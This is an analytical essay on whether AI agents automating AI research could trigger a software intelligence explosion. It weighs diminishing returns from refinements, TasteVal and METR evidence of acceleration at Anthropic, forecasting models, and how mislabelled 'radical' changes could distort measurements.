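Cunningham and Shetty also sketch a version in which the apples are improvements to the agents themselves, so agents grow taller as they pick. Progress sustains itself if each 1% of the tree they pick extends their reach to more than another 1%. An explosion could then consist entirely of low-hanging fruit, provided there is enough fruit at each height. They call this version a proof of concept and have no data on the shape of the tree.

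How difficult a change is for an agent is a separate question from whether the change is radical or incremental. A radical change could be easy if it takes five minutes to test. An incremental change that pays off only in an enormous training run could be hard, because testing it takes so much compute. For roughly this reason, agents are expected to do less well at pretraining, the long first stage of training on text, than at improving prompts.

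### How refinements run out

A numerical example shows why new designs might matter. Suppose that each refinement of a design brings half the gain of the one before, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the first refinement doubles efficiency, the second multiplies it by √2 (about 1.41) and the third by the fourth root of 2 (about 1.19). Because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, the total gain from refinements is limited to 2², or 4-fold. The first five already bring 3.8-fold. Agents that worked a thousand times faster would approach this limit sooner but wouldn't raise it. A new design that allowed another 4-fold gain from refinements would raise it to 16-fold.

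Whether there is a limit depends on how quickly the gains shrink. Suppose instead that refinement number n multiplies efficiency by 2^(1/n). The first two gains are the same as before, and the third is 1.26 instead of 1.19. The sum of the exponents, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, has no upper limit, so total efficiency has none either. A hundred refinements multiply it by about 36, and a million multiply it by about 21,500.

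This second pool never runs out, but agents couldn't use it to accelerate growth. After many refinements, efficiency rises roughly as n^0.69. If every refinement takes the same effort, λ/β is 0.69 and growth slows. If the first gain were 4-fold and later ones shrank in the same way, the ratio would be 1.39 and growth would speed up without any new designs.

Three gains from a real project would hardly be enough to distinguish these cases, because the difference between 1.19 and 1.26 may be smaller than the uncertainty about how much each change contributed. Shrinking gains show that refinements are getting harder to find, which the growth model already assumes, but not that they will run out.

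### The skeptical argument

The case against an explosion driven by refinement has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents mostly refine existing designs.
2. The refinements to any one design run out.
3. Only architectural or radical changes open up new refinements.
4. Agents rarely make such changes.
5. Progress driven by agents will therefore speed up for a while and then stall.

Cunningham and Shetty cite Karpathy, Tao and the language-model researcher Nathan Lambert, among others, for the view that AI picks only low-hanging fruit. This claim is about what agents have done so far, and someone can accept it without accepting the conclusion.

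Graded tasks provide good evidence that agents mostly refine existing work, since TasteVal's labeling model found no inventions in them. AI systems' improvements to the NanoGPT speedrun were also modest. One replaced slow loops with faster library calls and cut training time by about 1.2%. Another merged two operations on the graphics processor and cut it by about 0.9%. But a shallow change can be valuable when a company runs the code at huge scale. Google reported that its agent AlphaEvolve sped up a key part of the training code for its Gemini models by 23% and recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources through better scheduling.

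### How far refinement has gone

The historical evidence that refinements run out is mixed. Modest changes produced about nine-tenths of the speedrun's gain, but many were published ideas that the contestants could borrow. Over the longer period since 2012, two large changes seem to account for most of the progress. These findings suggest that refinement can produce large gains after somebody has found a good design, which is roughly the skeptic's view.

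How far refinement can go also depends on who does it. Anthropic regularly tests how much each new model can speed up training code. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025 and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Speeding up existing code is probably mostly refinement, so anyone who looked only at the older model's result would have badly underestimated the gains still available from refinement. The 52-fold gain doesn't mean that Anthropic's real training runs became 52 times faster, since engineers may already have optimized those.

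A pool can also run out too late to help a government that has to respond to the progress made before then. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, λ/β is 0.7, so progress slows down from the start. The first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 35% longer than the last. Software still becomes about 30 times better in a bit under a year. Eth and Davidson compare this, very roughly, with the current yearly improvement from software, hardware and spending combined, and add that these systems would already be extremely capable at the start of the year.

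### What opens up new refinements

The premise that only architectural or radical changes open up new refinements is false as it stands. At least two later speedrun records built on Muon, which is a modular innovation. Chinchilla's rule, one of the two large changes since 2012, is an incremental innovation.

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, may be a more recent example. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of AI capability it examined. The best fit used separate trends for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. This looks like a new pool, which developers opened without replacing the transformer. The change could count as incremental or architectural, depending on whether the grader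 lists the stages of training as components.

A weaker version of the premise seems right. Somebody has to find the changes that make many further improvements possible, since most changes don't. But a change's innovation type isn't a reliable guide to whether it will.

People could keep finding new designs while agents refine them, but the benefit would be limited. Suppose people find a new design every two years, each yields a 4-fold improvement once refined, and refining it by hand takes the whole two years. If agents learn to do the refining in two months, the improvement comes earlier in each cycle, but progress is still 4-fold every two years. Lasting acceleration requires new designs to arrive faster. That might happen if agents free people from routine work and run their experiments, in which case agents could contribute a great deal to new designs without proposing any.

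### Rare ideas in large numbers

People rarely have new ideas, so a low rate of them wouldn't distinguish agents from people. None of the experts in TasteVal produced an invention. The number of new designs found also depends on the number of ideas tested. If people test 1,000 ideas a year and 1% of those ideas open up new refinements, they find 10 new designs. Agents with a rate of 0.1% would match them by testing 10,000 ideas a year.

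Testing takes computing power, though, and in a software intelligence explosion the hardware is fixed. Ajeya Cotra of METR gives a simple rule in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that treats labor and computing power for experiments as equally important, so research output is proportional to √(labor × computing power). Under this rule, a hundred times as much labor with the same computing power produces ten times the output. That makes up for a rate of new ideas ten times lower, but not a hundred times lower.

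The rule may be too lenient or too strict. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if labor and experiments can't substitute for each other, a shortage of computing power could stop the feedback. They add that human labor could also be a bottleneck if agents lack the taste to do some part of the research. Eth and Davidson respond to the concern about computing power that better algorithms have also reduced the computing experiments need in the past, so the same hardware can run more of them as software improves.

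### Agents that keep improving

The premise that agents rarely open up new refinements applies to particular models at a particular time. Cunningham and Shetty quote Tao as saying that AI had helped solve about fifty of Erdős's problems, that about six hundred remained, and that the next big advance in models might solve "a few more". Within months, AI systems had settled several much more famous conjectures. Their ability to solve hard problems in mathematics had improved a great deal, but it may not have improved as much in AI research, where checking an idea is slow and noisy.

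TasteVal provides some evidence from AI research itself. The compute multiplier of the best models, which measures how efficiently they use experiments compared with experts, doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3.0 months since. But Jaffe and Sherburn found no such change in the quality of the models' final results, which has doubled every 14.6 months throughout when measured against the experts' results.

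We would expect this pattern if agents were finding easy improvements faster but not finding much harder ones. Another explanation is that scores on these tasks get harder to raise as they improve, so a large gain in efficiency produces only a small gain in score. The experts face the same difficulty, so a model with far more ability than they have might score only slightly higher. Plotting each model's progress from the same strong starting point would help distinguish between these explanations.

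The tasks also come with clear scores, which research into new designs often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, the compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The two models lost a similar proportion, which suggests that models start from a lower level on vaguer tasks but gives no sign that they progress more slowly.

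### TasteVal's rate in two forecasting models

Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured trend into two existing models of AI progress, both of which use points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a measure of general capability. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points since December 2025.

The AI Futures Model, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, allows for a "taste-only singularity", in which better research taste alone makes each doubling of AI's help with research come faster than the last. The table compares the results under Kokotajlo's own parameters with those after the substitution. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

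| | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| ECI points per doubling of taste | About 8 | 4.6 |
| Probability of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of ASI | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Probability of ASI before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". They assume that the trend continues, that it is the same in a frontier laboratory as on a single processor, and that the parts of taste they didn't measure, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve equally fast. If those parts improve more slowly, the extrapolations are upper limits. The AI Futures Model can't show the slowdown they think possible if further progress requires novel ideas, because it too represents software with a single number, as Cunningham and Shetty note. The 88% therefore doesn't account for most of the skeptic's concern.

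Cunningham and colleagues, who built the other model, calculate that progress sustains its own acceleration if each additional ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers, and they think it has been rising. Their estimate counts only the research work that AI does and leaves out any improvement in the choice of experiments.

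TasteVal's trend provides that second effect. With it included, the threshold is met for most of the range of assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, provided AI directs every experiment and no money goes to human researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the threshold is met only in the upper half of the range, and only if experiments take no more than about 30% of spending. So the result depends heavily on full automation, which would require agents to supply whatever new designs the work needs.

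### What people mean by self-improvement

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for different things, so their forecasts of it can seem closer together or further apart than they are. In a note on the economics paper, METR lists Karpathy among those who apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research. Lambert uses it only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic use it for AI that improves itself with full autonomy.

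In May 2026 Clark put the chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 at 60%. As Favaro and Clark use the term, this is a forecast about automation. It could come true while λ/β stayed below 1, in which case progress would slow after AI took over the research. Lambert could therefore accept the forecast and still deny that an explosion was coming.

METR's note takes no firm position on whether an intelligence explosion will happen. It lists several reasons an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data or computing and the possibility that AI becomes good at only some kinds of algorithmic improvement, which is close to the skeptic's worry. The note's two authors don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

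### Acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence about a frontier laboratory comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff inside the company between August 12 and October 29, 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI.

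METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement, on Anthropic's version of the ECI, gave a factor of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's view that growth in training computing doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the original, so AI would be making progress about 1.7 times faster. If the pace rose to only 1.4 times the original, which is the lower estimate,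 the same calculation gives 1.3.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

Cotra, who didn't work on the investigation or see the redacted material, argues that if overall progress doubled, researchers' productivity must have risen by much more. Progress comes partly from more training computing, which AI didn't speed up. For example, if software had been supplying 60% of progress, it would have to improve 2.7 times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows a range of 2 to 3 times for this software speedup. By the square-root rule, labor must then have become 4 to 9 times as productive. Because faster progress uses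 up the easy improvements sooner, Cotra raises the estimate to roughly 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty.

Anthropic staff informally report a similar figure, about 12 times, but such reports are weak confirmation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer and calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But it may not compound, and doubling the pace for one year adds only one extra year of progress. That doubling could be the start of a self-sustaining acceleration, or of a few generations of more capable agents, each solving problems that the last one couldn't. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a theoretical paper from 2026, argues more generally that progress can be rapid without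 amplifying itself, and that amplification can start before any acceleration is visible.

The two explanations make different predictions. If agents are running out of refinements, each new model should help less than the last. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year, which counts against an early stall. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how hard METR looked for diminishing returns or what it found.

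The public figures also don't show what kinds of change produced the acceleration, because a capability index rises by the same amount whether Anthropic's models tuned a thousand settings or found a new way to train. If most of the changes were incremental, the skeptic would have to accept that refinement can double the pace of a leading laboratory, at least for a year. If some were new designs, that would count against the premise that agents rarely make them. Anthropic could help settle this by having outsiders grade a sample of its changes, even if it published only the share of each type.

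METR was more definite about the need for caution in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### When 2% of the labels are wrong

Grading such a sample would have to be very accurate. Suppose people have been finding one new design a year, and each yields a 4-fold gain after refinement. Agents then take over the research and make 1,000 successful changes a year, but only one every two years is a radical change that opens up new refinements. The true rate of radical changes is then 0.05%, and progress slows to 4-fold every two years, which is half the earlier pace on a logarithmic scale.

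Suppose that a grader recognizes all of these radical changes but also labels 2% of the other changes as radical. The grader will report about 20.5 radical changes a year when the true number is 0.5, and would still report about 20 if the agents made none. Anyone who relied on the report would conclude that agents find new designs about twenty times as fast as people did, when they actually find them half as fast.

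Missing radical changes does much less damage than mislabeling ordinary changes as radical. A grader who missed half of the radical changes and made no other mistakes would report one every four years, and readers would still correctly conclude that agents were slower than people. A grader who caught every radical change would have to mislabel fewer than 1 in 2,000 ordinary changes for readers to reach the same conclusion.

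The number of false labels also grows with the agents' output. If agents made 10,000 changes the next year and found no more new designs than before, the reported number would still rise from about 20 to about 200, and readers could easily mistake that increase for the start of an intelligence explosion.

At 1,000 changes a year, people could review all 20 or so candidates by hand. They would need to check more than the label, since a radical change can lead nowhere. They could also return to each candidate after some months and count the later improvements that depended on it.
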